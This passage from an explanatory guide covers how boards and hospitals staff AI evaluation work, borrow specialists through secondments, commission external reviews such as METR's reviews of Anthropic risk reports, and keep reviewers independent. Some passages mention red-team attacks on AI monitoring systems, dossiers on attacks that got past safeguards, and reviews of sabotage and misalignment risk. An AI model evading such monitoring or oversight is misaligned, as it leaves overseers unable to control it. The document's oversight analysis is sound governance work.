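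A joint appointment with a university can work for a single hospital. Two days a week comes to about 600 hours a year, enough to do the reviews and some training for board members. The university pays for the other three days and provides colleagues who work on similar problems. At Duke University, Michael Pencina has been both a professor of biostatistics and chief data scientist of the university's health system. The hospital should ask whether the university department receives money from AI vendors, and agree in advance what the academic may publish.

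Small agencies often add AI duties to an existing job. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission made its chief data officer, Beth Puchek, its chief AI officer as well, according to ExecutiveGov's *Beth Puchek Named CPSC Chief AI Officer*. This is cheap and gives the work to someone who knows the agency's data. But her duties include finding and introducing AI tools. An officer who introduces tools is close to being the applicant, so an agency that combines posts this way needs somebody else to review the dossiers.

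Employers can also train their existing staff. A hospital statistician may take a year to become useful at running an evaluation harness, but she already knows the patients' records and is less likely to leave for an AI company. Public bodies may need permission to do this. In *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, Mian (2026) told a parliamentary committee that replacing temporary contractors with permanent skills would require help from the centre of government, such as exempting early-career programmes from limits on staff numbers. Employers can also borrow a specialist from another organisation, though this brings its own terms and conflicts of interest.

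### Keeping a specialist who works alone

A lone specialist has nobody to catch her mistakes. If she misreads a grader, the committee will probably repeat the error in its decision. She also works every day with the teams whose proposals she reviews, and may grow reluctant to disappoint them. The hospital could pay an outside evaluator to repeat one review in ten without seeing her conclusions. If the two disagree, the chair should ask both to explain their reasoning before deciding who is right.

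Skills in this field go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's decision to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro suggests. AISI gives its staff five learning days a year, a stipend and money for conferences, and a specialist with no expert colleagues probably needs more than that. Once a year, the committee can give her a new version of the hiring test with different faults to find. The result should guide her training but not affect her pay, because linking it to pay would give her a reason to study for the test.

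She will also leave eventually. AISI's appointments last 24 months unless it extends them, and those on the 2025 list begin to run out in about spring 2027. It asked for a three-year stay from its new director, but described this as an expectation that binds neither side. Its careers page already lists two of its best-known recruits, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, as former chief scientist and former research director.

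When one person leaves, AISI still has about a hundred technical staff, while the hospital has none. If the hospital's engineer gives three months' notice and a replacement takes six months to start, the committee has no engineer for three months. If two high-risk proposals arrive at random times each year, the chance that at least one arrives during that gap is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%.

The hospital can prepare for this while she is still there. She should keep her scripts, settings and review notes where the secretariat can find them, and a colleague in information security should test the notes by rerunning one of her old reviews from them alone. The committee should also have a contract with an outside reviewer before it needs one, and a rule that high-risk proposals wait until somebody competent has read them.

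## Borrowing specialists through secondments and fellowships

A hospital that has lost its only evaluation engineer may be able to borrow one for a year through a secondment. The secondee keeps her contract with her permanent employer (the home organisation) and stays on its payroll. A manager at the borrowing organisation (the host) directs her daily work, and she goes back at the end. GovXchange, a British Civil Service programme that matches secondees with public bodies, recommends that the host reimburse the home organisation for her salary plus VAT, but the two can agree on a smaller share or none.

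A secondment can begin sooner than most jobs. The Welsh Government's *Secondment Policy* (2025) allows at least four weeks to arrange one, and requires managers to delay the start until everyone has signed the agreement.

### Three government schemes

Under the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018), British departments may take secondees from companies, charities and universities for up to two years without an open competition. They need the Commission's approval for a longer stay, a second secondment within 12 months, or a senior or highly paid post. This exception is separate from the class approvals that AISI obtained. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026) invites software developers, data architects and similar specialists from industry and academia for 6 to 12 months.

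The American scheme dates from the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the federal personnel office (OPM), lists who can lend staff: state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and certified "other organizations", which must show a letter confirming their nonprofit status. The borrower and lender divide the cost, and whichever benefits more should normally pay more. A secondee may lead a project but may not rate the agency's staff, and the agency should not offer her a permanent job. OPM thinks agencies underuse the scheme, particularly for hard-to-fill posts.

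The European Commission calls its secondees seconded national experts (SNEs). Its *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008) normally allows secondments only from public administrations and intergovernmental organisations, so that private interests do not compromise the Commission's independence. Officials can admit experts from independent nonprofit universities and research organisations case by case, and the commissioner responsible for staff can make further exceptions. Experts assist officials but cannot manage them or commit the Commission, and only the Commission can approve the results of their work. The 2008 decision still applies, according to *SNE recruitment* (2026).

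| | UK civil service | US Intergovernmental Personnel Act | EU seconded national experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company lend staff? | Yes | Not normally | Only by special exception |
| Who pays? | The employer, which the department usually reimburses | The two organisations negotiate | The employer; the Commission usually adds a living allowance |
| How long? | Up to two years, or longer with approval | Up to two years, then up to two more | Six months to two years at first; four in total, exceptionally six |
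| Notice to end early | Whatever the agreement sets | 30 days where possible | Normally three months |
| Return | To the home employer, on terms in the agreement | To the same post or a comparable one | To the home employer, which has kept her status and pension rights |

The schemes differ most on whether private employers can lend staff. A British department can borrow staff from an AI developer and manage the conflict of interest by contract, while the American and European rules exclude most such loans. The stricter rules are easier to enforce but shut out many of the people with the most recent experience. A hospital can set its own policy, subject to employment law and any rules of its health system.

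### Fellowships and their funders

Fellowships also place specialists in public bodies for a fixed term, but a third party often recruits and pays the fellows. In the programme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, for example, scientific societies sponsor many of the fellows who work in Congress, while federal agencies generally pay for their own.

Private funding is more controversial. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics objected to the foundation's ties to leading AI developers, and feared that the fellows would focus policymakers on speculative future dangers and promote rules that favour large companies. Defenders of such programmes argue that the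 host directs the fellow's work, and that public offices could not otherwise afford this expertise.

Both arguments have some force. A funder can have influence without giving a fellow instructions, by choosing people who already share its views. But a host can remove much of that influence by interviewing several candidates, setting the work itself and publishing the source of the money. A review board should also ask what the funder invests in, and whether the funder can withdraw the money during the placement if it dislikes a decision.

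### Choosing a lender

The table compares possible lenders by their work and interests. The comparisons are judgements, not a record of how the lenders' secondees have performed.

| Lender | What its staff are likely to do well | Likely conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| University | Statistics, test design, criticism of methods | Grants or free computing from developers; a wish to publish |
| Public laboratory | Running harnesses and red-team tests | Agreements with developers that limit what staff can share |
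| Another regulator | Questioning applicants, recording reasons, knowing the field's rules | Loyalty to its own policy, and perhaps hopes of a job in industry |
| Audit firm | Sampling records, checking that controls work | Other work for the applicant, or hopes of winning some |
| AI developer | Current hands-on knowledge of models and their failures | An interest in its own products, its competitors' and the standard the board sets |

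For the invented hospital, a university is probably the best place to borrow a specialist from. Its statisticians may already know the patient records, and the hospital can check the university's research grants for links to vendors. An evaluation engineer from another hospital would be as good, if that hospital can spare her. An audit firm would be more useful for checking whether the monitoring plan works after launch than for reading grader code.

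### What happens when staff move between regulator and industry

Secondees know where they will work next, which may affect their judgments. There is little direct evidence of this, but economists have studied a similar problem among financial regulators who leave to work in the industry they supervised.

They explain these moves in two main ways. Under the "quid pro quo" hypothesis, a regulator goes easy on a bank in the hope of a job there. Under the "regulatory schooling" hypothesis, banks hire regulators because they understand complicated rules. An ambitious examiner then has a reason to be strict, or to favour complicated rules, because that makes her knowledge more valuable.

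*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared moves into and out of US bank regulation with enforcement actions across states. If leniency helped regulators get industry jobs, fewer should leave when enforcement is intense. Instead, more people joined and left during those periods, though the rise in departures was much smaller. This fits the schooling explanation better. Agencies also struggled to retain staff, especially the more educated.

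The study is only partly reassuring. It tracked flows of workers, which cannot show whether a particular examiner softened a particular decision. Lucca also worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which itself supervises banks. The economist John Cochrane (2014) welcomed the data but noted the authors' own caution and called the paper a good first step.

Later work by Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggests the opposite. According to *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026), they studied US federal employees and estimated that in agencies with broad powers, little political supervision and frequent contact with high-paying industries, 49% of regulators respond to the prospect of industry jobs. These regulators give up 7.4% of their potential wages to keep that option open. Regulators who later moved to industry also began fewer enforcement actions and issued rules that cost less to comply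 with.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* examined financial firms' hiring of former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. The firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day a hire was announced. Investors evidently valued these people, but the rise doesn't show whether they expected expertise or favours.

Both explanations could be true of different agencies, or of different people in the same one. The two main studies also measured different things: one followed job flows, and the other looked at what regulators did. The later findings are more relevant to a board, and are a good reason not to rely on a secondee's professional pride alone. But a ban on movement also has drawbacks. Seru told PBS that closing the revolving door would be devastating for agencies that depend on a supply of skilled people.

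Unlike these regulators, a secondee already has a job in industry. She does not need to impress a future employer by being lenient or strict, but her current employer still decides her pay and promotion. If the applicant competes with her employer, her employer may gain from a refusal, which neither explanation covers.

### Terms the board should require

A board can adapt the clauses below, with a lawyer's help. The secondee, her employer and the host should all sign them.

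1. Before the secondment starts, the secondee and her employer will declare any shares, share options, grants, paid work and close family ties that connect them with an applicant, the developer of its underlying model or a competitor of either. They will report any change within five working days. The secondee will sell any shareholding that the chair considers significant, or stand aside from every application it affects.
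2. The secondee will take no part in an application from her employer, its customers, suppliers or investors, or its competitors. She will not read the dossier, attend the discussion or advise whoever reviews it. The chair will decide doubtful cases and record the reasons.
3. The host will not ask the secondee for her employer's confidential information. Neither she nor her employer will use or disclose confidential information that belongs to the host or an applicant, during the secondment or afterwards.
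4. For twelve months after the secondment ends, the secondee will not work on a product that competes with one whose confidential dossier she has read, or on any bid against that applicant. Her employer will give her other work at the same pay.
5. At least a month before she leaves, the secondee will hand over her written methods, scripts, settings and review notes. A colleague will repeat one of her reviews from these materials without her help. The host may use and change the scripts permanently.
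6. Either organisation may end the secondment with one month's notice. The host may end it immediately if a conflict of interest arises that the parties cannot manage.

Official schemes already contain much of this. Before a secondment to the European Commission begins, the expert and her employer must confirm in writing that they know of no reason she should not do the work. She cannot keep or acquire interests in companies under the Commission's authority if those interests might impair her independence, and she must declare her spouse's paid professional work. The UK Civil Service's template *Secondment Agreement* protects both sides' confidential information and allows immediate termination over a conflict of interest that cannot be managed.

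The waiting period needs more adaptation. The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* can delay a former civil servant's new job or keep her out of parts of the new employer's business. They apply for two years after senior officials leave and normally for one year after others do. She may need permission to take the job if, among other reasons, she has had access to commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors. The published list of people covered includes civil servants lent to outside organisations but not outsiders lent to the civil service, so the template applies the rules to those outsiders by contract.

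But a secondee already has a job to return to, often on the next working day, so Clause 4 restricts what she does there for twelve months. That length is a compromise. Evaluation results for an AI model may be out of date by then, but knowledge of how a competitor builds its safeguards could stay useful for longer. A two-year restriction would protect applicants better but make employers less willing to lend staff.

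The usual handover rules, such as the Welsh policy's requirement that managers recover a secondee's notes and records, are weaker than a board needs. Clause 5 therefore adds the same rerun test that the hospital needs for its own engineer's notes. A hospital can manage with a permanent licence to use the specialist's work. The British template gives the department this licence and the individual the intellectual property, while the European rules give all the rights to the EU.

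### A developer's evaluator and a competitor's application

Suppose a developer called Alder lends the hospital an evaluation engineer from January to December. In April, a vendor applies to install an assistant that drafts discharge letters. It runs on a model from Birch, Alder's main competitor. (Both developers are invented.)

The engineer has declared her Alder shares, but disclosure alone doesn't solve the problem. Even selling them would remove only one financial interest, because she will still return to Alder in January. Clause 2 requires her to stand aside, whereas a recusal clause that covered only her employer's products wouldn't clearly apply to Birch's.

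If she reviewed the dossier, the committee could not correct for her bias, because it cannot know which way the bias would go. She might be harsh because a refusal would help Alder, or lenient because Alder may want to sell to the hospital later and would face whatever standard the committee sets now. Even if she found a real and serious fault, the vendor could dismiss it as a competitor's complaint.

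The dossier may also describe attacks that got past Birch's safeguards. If the engineer reads it, the hospital will have almost no way to find out whether she uses that knowledge at Alder. The secretariat should therefore keep the dossier where she cannot open it, rather than rely on her promise in clause 3.

The waiting period matters if she reviewed another product built on Birch's model in February, before Alder entered that market. She will still remember in April what she read. Under clause 4, Alder would have to keep her off competing products for the following year. If Alder refuses to sign such a clause, the hospital should not show her any confidential dossier from a company that might become Alder's competitor.

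The terms protect the decision but make the hospital's evaluation engineer much less useful. She has 346 hours of reviews a year. If half of the eight medium-risk proposals and both high-risk ones involve models from Alder or its competitors, she must stand aside from 208 of those hours (4 × 12 + 2 × 80), or 60%. By April she has probably not trained a colleague to take over, so the hospital needs another reviewer for the discharge assistant.

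A developer's evaluator would be more useful as a teacher. She could work through invented dossiers with the committee, show the statistician how to sample transcripts, and help build a small harness for rerunning evaluations. Someone with no ties to Alder should check the harness before the hospital uses it on a real application, because even a routine choice, such as how the harness stores a model's earlier reasoning, can favour one developer's models.

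## Commissioning an external review

When the hospital's borrowed engineer has to withdraw from reviewing an application, the committee can commission an external reviewer. It should first decide what it wants that person to do, because people use "external review" for three different jobs.

In an argument review, the reviewer reads the applicant's case and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In an independent test, the reviewer runs the system and reports how it behaved. In a procedural audit, the reviewer checks whether the applicant followed the procedures it describes.

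| | Argument review | Independent test | Procedural audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the applicant's evidence justify its conclusion? | How does the system behave when somebody else tests it? | Did the applicant do what it says it does? |
| The reviewer needs | The dossier, the documents behind it and staff who can answer questions | The system, in the configuration the board would approve | Records, logs and interviews |
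| At the hospital | Do the 2,000 past visits show that the assistant is safe for the most urgent patients? | How many of 100 fresh visits does it place too low? | Did the vendor retest after each update, as its policy requires? |
| What it can miss | A fault that no document mentions | Harms the testers did not look for | A bad procedure that everybody followed |

A board that needs one kind of external review can easily commission another by mistake. An auditor could confirm that a developer's monitoring system ran every day for a month without learning whether it catches anything. METR's *Updates*, a list of the nonprofit's publications, lists two 2026 exercises in which testers spent three weeks attacking such systems, first at Anthropic and then at OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities in both.

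### Who offers each kind

METR does argument reviews and independent tests without payment. METR's *Featured Research* lists tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR ran without the companies' involvement, which it could do because anyone can download those models. An argument review is harder to do without the company's involvement because the supporting documents are usually confidential. METR concentrates on the most advanced models, so a hospital is unlikely to get its help.

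A hospital will more often use a commercial firm. Security companies run red-team tests, while audit firms and certification bodies carry out procedural audits. Buyers have little information for comparing these firms. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the UK's accreditation service certify firms against requirements that AISI would help to set. In the meantime, a board can give a firm the same test with planted faults that it gives job candidates, or ask to see an old report with the client's name removed.

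University researchers are well suited to argument reviews that depend on statistics or study design, if they can deliver in weeks. Public institutes such as AISI mostly run independent tests, and they choose which models to test.

A board cannot commission the scientific panel of independent experts that the EU's AI Act provides for. The panel advises the EU AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The European Commission can then demand access to the model and appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate it. A deployment committee can ask its vendor whether the Commission has opened such an evaluation of the underlying model.

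Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to find their own peer reviewers. A department fills in a questionnaire that assigns its system one of four impact levels. It must consult a qualified expert for a system at level two or three, and at least two experts for a system at level four. The experts can come from government, universities, nongovernmental organisations or specialist contractors. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use. This is normally an argument review, so the expert may not notice a faulty grader unless the department hands over the code. But the rule does get the review finished before launch, and many voluntary reviews of AI models were not finished by then.

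### Write the question first

A good question for an external reviewer specifies the version, the use, the harm and the limit: "Does the evidence show that version 2.5, used by nurses at the front desk, places fewer than 5% of the most urgent patients too low?" "Is the triage assistant safe?" is too broad to answer in a few weeks. Writing a precise question can also expose a gap in the evidence before the review starts. The vendor's test included only 50 of the most urgent patients. Even if the assistant had placed all 50 correctly, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 6% on its true miss rate, so the test could not have shown that the rate was below 5%.

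The board should write the reviewer's question itself, because whoever writes it also decides what the reviewer leaves out. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered the section on automated research and development but not the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. A director who heard only that METR had reviewed the report could easily assume that the review covered every section.

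Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report and recommended that it do so next time. METR reviewed parts of that report, but by arrangement with Anthropic, so an overseer with its own questions would have had to commission a separate review.

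### Match the access to the question

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels for outside testers. Each level sets how much access testers have to the model and how much information they receive about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: testers send inputs and read outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
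| AL2 | Grey-box: testers also see some internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next token | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: testers see all the internals and can train the model further | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a deployment decision that depends on the results |

Deeper access makes it less likely that testers will miss a dangerous ability. More information and time also help them avoid exaggerating one, because they can rerun a test that gave an odd result. The main risk is leaks. Token probabilities, for example, can reveal details of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access only to the files a reviewer needs, and a named member of staff to handle requests.

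The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match the code's three standards: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. This is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

Taken literally, the last entry in the table would put nearly every review that a board commissions at AL3, since the board's decision depends on the result. A hospital can't get that level of access, because its vendor probably rents the underlying model and has never seen the internals either. But a contract can mix the levels. The hospital needs only black-box access to the exact version it would install, along with much more than minimal information: the tasks, configuration file, grader code, transcripts and results table.

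For an argument review, the documents matter more than the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another section of the same report, METR also had a large amount of internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold, though Anthropic had said it did not believe they had. The extra access let METR check the company's claim against internal evidence, but the two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them doesn't reveal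 how much that access changed the findings.

Some important facts appear in neither the documents nor the test results. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, called an assurance checklist. One was that METR's access was enough to get performance comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally. Another was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

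METR also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies. The hospital's reviewer could use a checklist of two or three lines, such as "nobody adjusted the prompt on the test visits" and "the log includes every red-team attempt", and then ask one of the vendor's engineers about the same points.

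### Set the dates before the decision

METR began its official review of the February report's section on automated R&D on March 6, 2026. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and the finished review on April 27, 52 days after it started. Anthropic had already released the model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February, so the review could not inform the release, though it could change how the company revised its report and argued about later models.

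METR's 2025 review took 69 days from the first official draft to publication, and it too covered models already in use. For a later project at Anthropic, METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. By contrast, Charnock and colleagues note that two outside testers, Apollo Research and AISI, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer's safety committee that wants a serious argument review should probably allow about two months. It can give the reviewer a draft of the argument while the model is in training, and save the last weeks for the final test results.

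The hospital has already ordered an eight-week silent trial of the triage assistant, so the review can take place at the same time:

1. In week 0, the committee, vendor and reviewer agree on the question, the version and the access. The secretariat saves a copy of the dossier that nobody can alter.
2. By the end of week 1, the reviewer confirms that the files open and the test account works.
3. In week 4, the reviewer sends the vendor a list of disagreements.
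4. In week 6, the vendor replies in writing.
5. In week 8, the trial ends and the reviewer receives the results.
6. In week 10, the members receive the final review, ten days before they meet.

If the vendor provides access two weeks late, the meeting should move back by two weeks. If the meeting date were fixed, a vendor could shorten the review by providing access late.

### Ask for findings claim by claim

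If a reviewer gives only an overall opinion, the board can't tell which parts of the applicant's argument are weak. METR's review of the February report is a good example of how to avoid this. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. The company focused on AI research, the field it knew best, and treated it as an early indicator for the others. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

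METR picked out five major claims and assessed each in three ways. "Adequacy of information" means that the developer explained its evidence clearly and left no gaps it could easily have filled. "Analytical rigor" means that the reasoning supports the claim and does not overstate the strength of the evidence. METR graded both on the same scale:

- "Sufficient" means that it found no issues, or only minor ones that are unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion.
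- "Significant issue(s)" means that at least one problem creates meaningful uncertainty about the claim, but does not affect the key conclusion.
- "Critical issue(s)" means that at least one problem is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion.

Separately, METR recorded whether it agreed with the claim, considering evidence from other sources. The grades below come from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, in the version that assumes Anthropic will make some expected corrections.

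| Anthropic's claim, in brief | Rigor | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe by this route is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| It would be very low even if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
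| If confidence in the model's limits falls, risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

It helps to keep agreement with a claim separate from the rigor of the argument for it. In the first and third rows, METR thought the claims were true but that Anthropic had argued for them badly.

The worst problem was the survey. Its crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could not have distinguished them from 16 people who put it at one in a thousand. METR regarded the small sample as only a minor issue, and a larger one would not have fixed this problem, because even 1,600 answers below 50% would not show that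 the chance is very low.

Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with people who had chosen the lowest answer. If employees sometimes misread the question in both directions, this procedure corrects only the errors that make the model look too capable. METR also thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-ups, which gave it no reason to think the pressure was strong.

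One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic's report still said, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." In its original review, METR (2026) treated this as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence, because the report had counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have reported fifteen answers below 50% after follow-up and one non-answer.

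Anthropic also gave no explicit reasons for thinking that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this assumption was probably right, but did not investigate it deeply because it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity. METR also pointed out that the danger does not require full automation, since progress could speed up enormously if AI systems carried out all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research.

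Overall, METR judged that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not do this work, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field.

### Get the applicant's reply

The applicant should see the reviewer's disagreements before the board does, because the applicant may be able to correct a misunderstanding, supply a missing file or fix a real fault. During METR's 2025 review, such exchanges helped reduce the list from 17 minor and 6 significant issues to 9 minor and 3 significant ones, although some issues on the final list were new.

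A board that receives only the final version can't see how much the dossier had to be corrected. METR dealt with this in 2026 by writing two versions of its review, one of the February report as it stood and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. The second version dropped the complaint about the missing answer, and METR recommends that readers use the first. METR (2026) did much the same in March, when Anthropic revised a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The hospital's committee should ask for the original list of disagreements, the vendor's reply and the final review together.

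For each item on the list, the vendor should write whether it accepts the criticism, what it has changed, and what evidence it has if it disagrees. General replies are much less useful. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times, and describes the company's threshold as AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

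Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping others go faster. He promised that an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its own policy would follow in the coming weeks, and a board with a decision to make should wait for it.

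METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that redactions covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers outside the company therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. A developer's own safety committee should insist on the unredacted version, whatever the company decides to publish.

### Acting on "right conclusion, inadequate evidence"

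Before treating a verdict like METR's as a pass, a board should find out which evidence persuaded the reviewer and whether that evidence would exist when the board has to decide. Months of harmless public use helped persuade METR, but nobody could have known about them in February. A safety committee that received the same criticisms before the release would have had only the survey, the company's other results and whatever METR had measured by then.

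In that position, the committee should defer or limit the release until the company fills the most important gap. METR's recommendations could easily become conditions. Anthropic could add an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" to its survey, or let employees give any percentage. It could also use neutral wording, ask more people and record how long each had used the model. Redoing the survey might take a couple of weeks. Outside the survey, Anthropic could track other signs of faster progress, such as spending on AI research. The committee should give each condition an owner and a date.

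Here the verdict arrived after the release, and the reviewer thinks the risk is very low, so there is little reason to withdraw the model. The board should still have the record corrected and refuse to accept the same argument for the next model. METR's conclusion covers Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. It explicitly excludes Claude Mythos Preview, and months of safe experience with a weaker model would be poor evidence about a stronger one.

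Suppose the hospital's reviewer concludes that the triage assistant is probably safe, but bases this on a study from two other hospitals because the vendor's evidence doesn't show it. The committee should add the study to the dossier and check which version those hospitals used, how many of their patients were in the most urgent group and whether their nurses could overrule the assistant. If these match the proposed use, the committee can approve the assistant and require the vendor to correct its own evidence. If the study tested an older version, the committee should defer, because its reviewer has already found the rest of the dossier inadequate.

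### Why a board can't rely on a public institute

AISI could do the independent testing for a developer's safety committee. It has the staff and equipment, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. But as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it depends on voluntary agreements with developers.

Those agreements came under strain in autumn 2026. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* describes a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. In a letter that month, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, Mythos 5.1. Politico then reported that the White House had asked leading developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17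 days.

In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express reported that ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely. Narayan was confident that the testing would continue, but added that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

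An interruption like this can ruin a board's timetable even if both the board and the developer want the review. If a safety committee had allowed 28 days for AISI's tests, a 17-day gap would have left 11 days for testing. The committee should decide in advance how long it will wait, and have a contract with another tester who can take over. If no outside test takes place, the dossier should record that plainly. Members should not take an institute's silence to mean that it found nothing wrong.

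AISI also chooses its own priorities, which concern national security and the most advanced models. A hospital can use its published results as background on the triage assistant's underlying model, but AISI will not test the assistant on emergency patients. At the end of November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but the companies can decline it.

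## Keeping external reviewers independent

An external reviewer can still depend on the applicant. In AI, the developer under review often chooses the reviewer, decides what the reviewer may see and publish, and in commercial work pays for the review. Each of these lets the developer influence the result without asking anyone to lie. For example, a firm that harshly criticised the last product may not get the contract to review the next one.

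### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the strongest evidence on choice and payment comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Normally, the plant picks the auditor and pays the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with a different arrangement. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. About half kept the old system, and the rest had auditors who worked under new rules:

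- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of being paid by the plant.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Back-checks indicated that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

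Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the cause was probably their incentives, not their skill or character. But the new rules were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A board that copies only the central payment may not get the full effect.

The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI reviewers, who also want repeat business. The back-checks are easiest to copy for independent tests. Suppose an outside firm runs the invented hospital's triage assistant on 100 fresh patient visits and saves the outputs. A second evaluator can then regrade a random 20. If the firm misreported 10 of the 100 results, there is about a 90% chance that the 20 include at least one of them. The second evaluator has an advantage over the staff in Gujarat, because saved outputs don't change between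 checks as a chimney's emissions do.

Back-checks are much less useful for an argument review, because two reviewers who disagree about whether the evidence supports a conclusion may both be honest. Random assignment also needs enough qualified reviewers. A dozen hospitals could agree on a list of five security firms and draw lots, but only a handful of organisations can examine an advanced developer's training methods, and they have different specialities. The plants also faced a regulator that could punish them for breaking a legal limit, whereas a developer that admits reviewers voluntarily may face no penalty for a bad report.

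### Who chooses the reviewer

British financial regulators can make a company pay for a review it doesn't control. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority can require a report on a financial company from a "skilled person", often an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The regulator decides what the report must cover. It can approve a reviewer the company proposes or appoint one itself, and the company pays either way. In recent years the FCA has ordered several dozen of these reviews a year, each costing from tens of thousands of pounds to several million.

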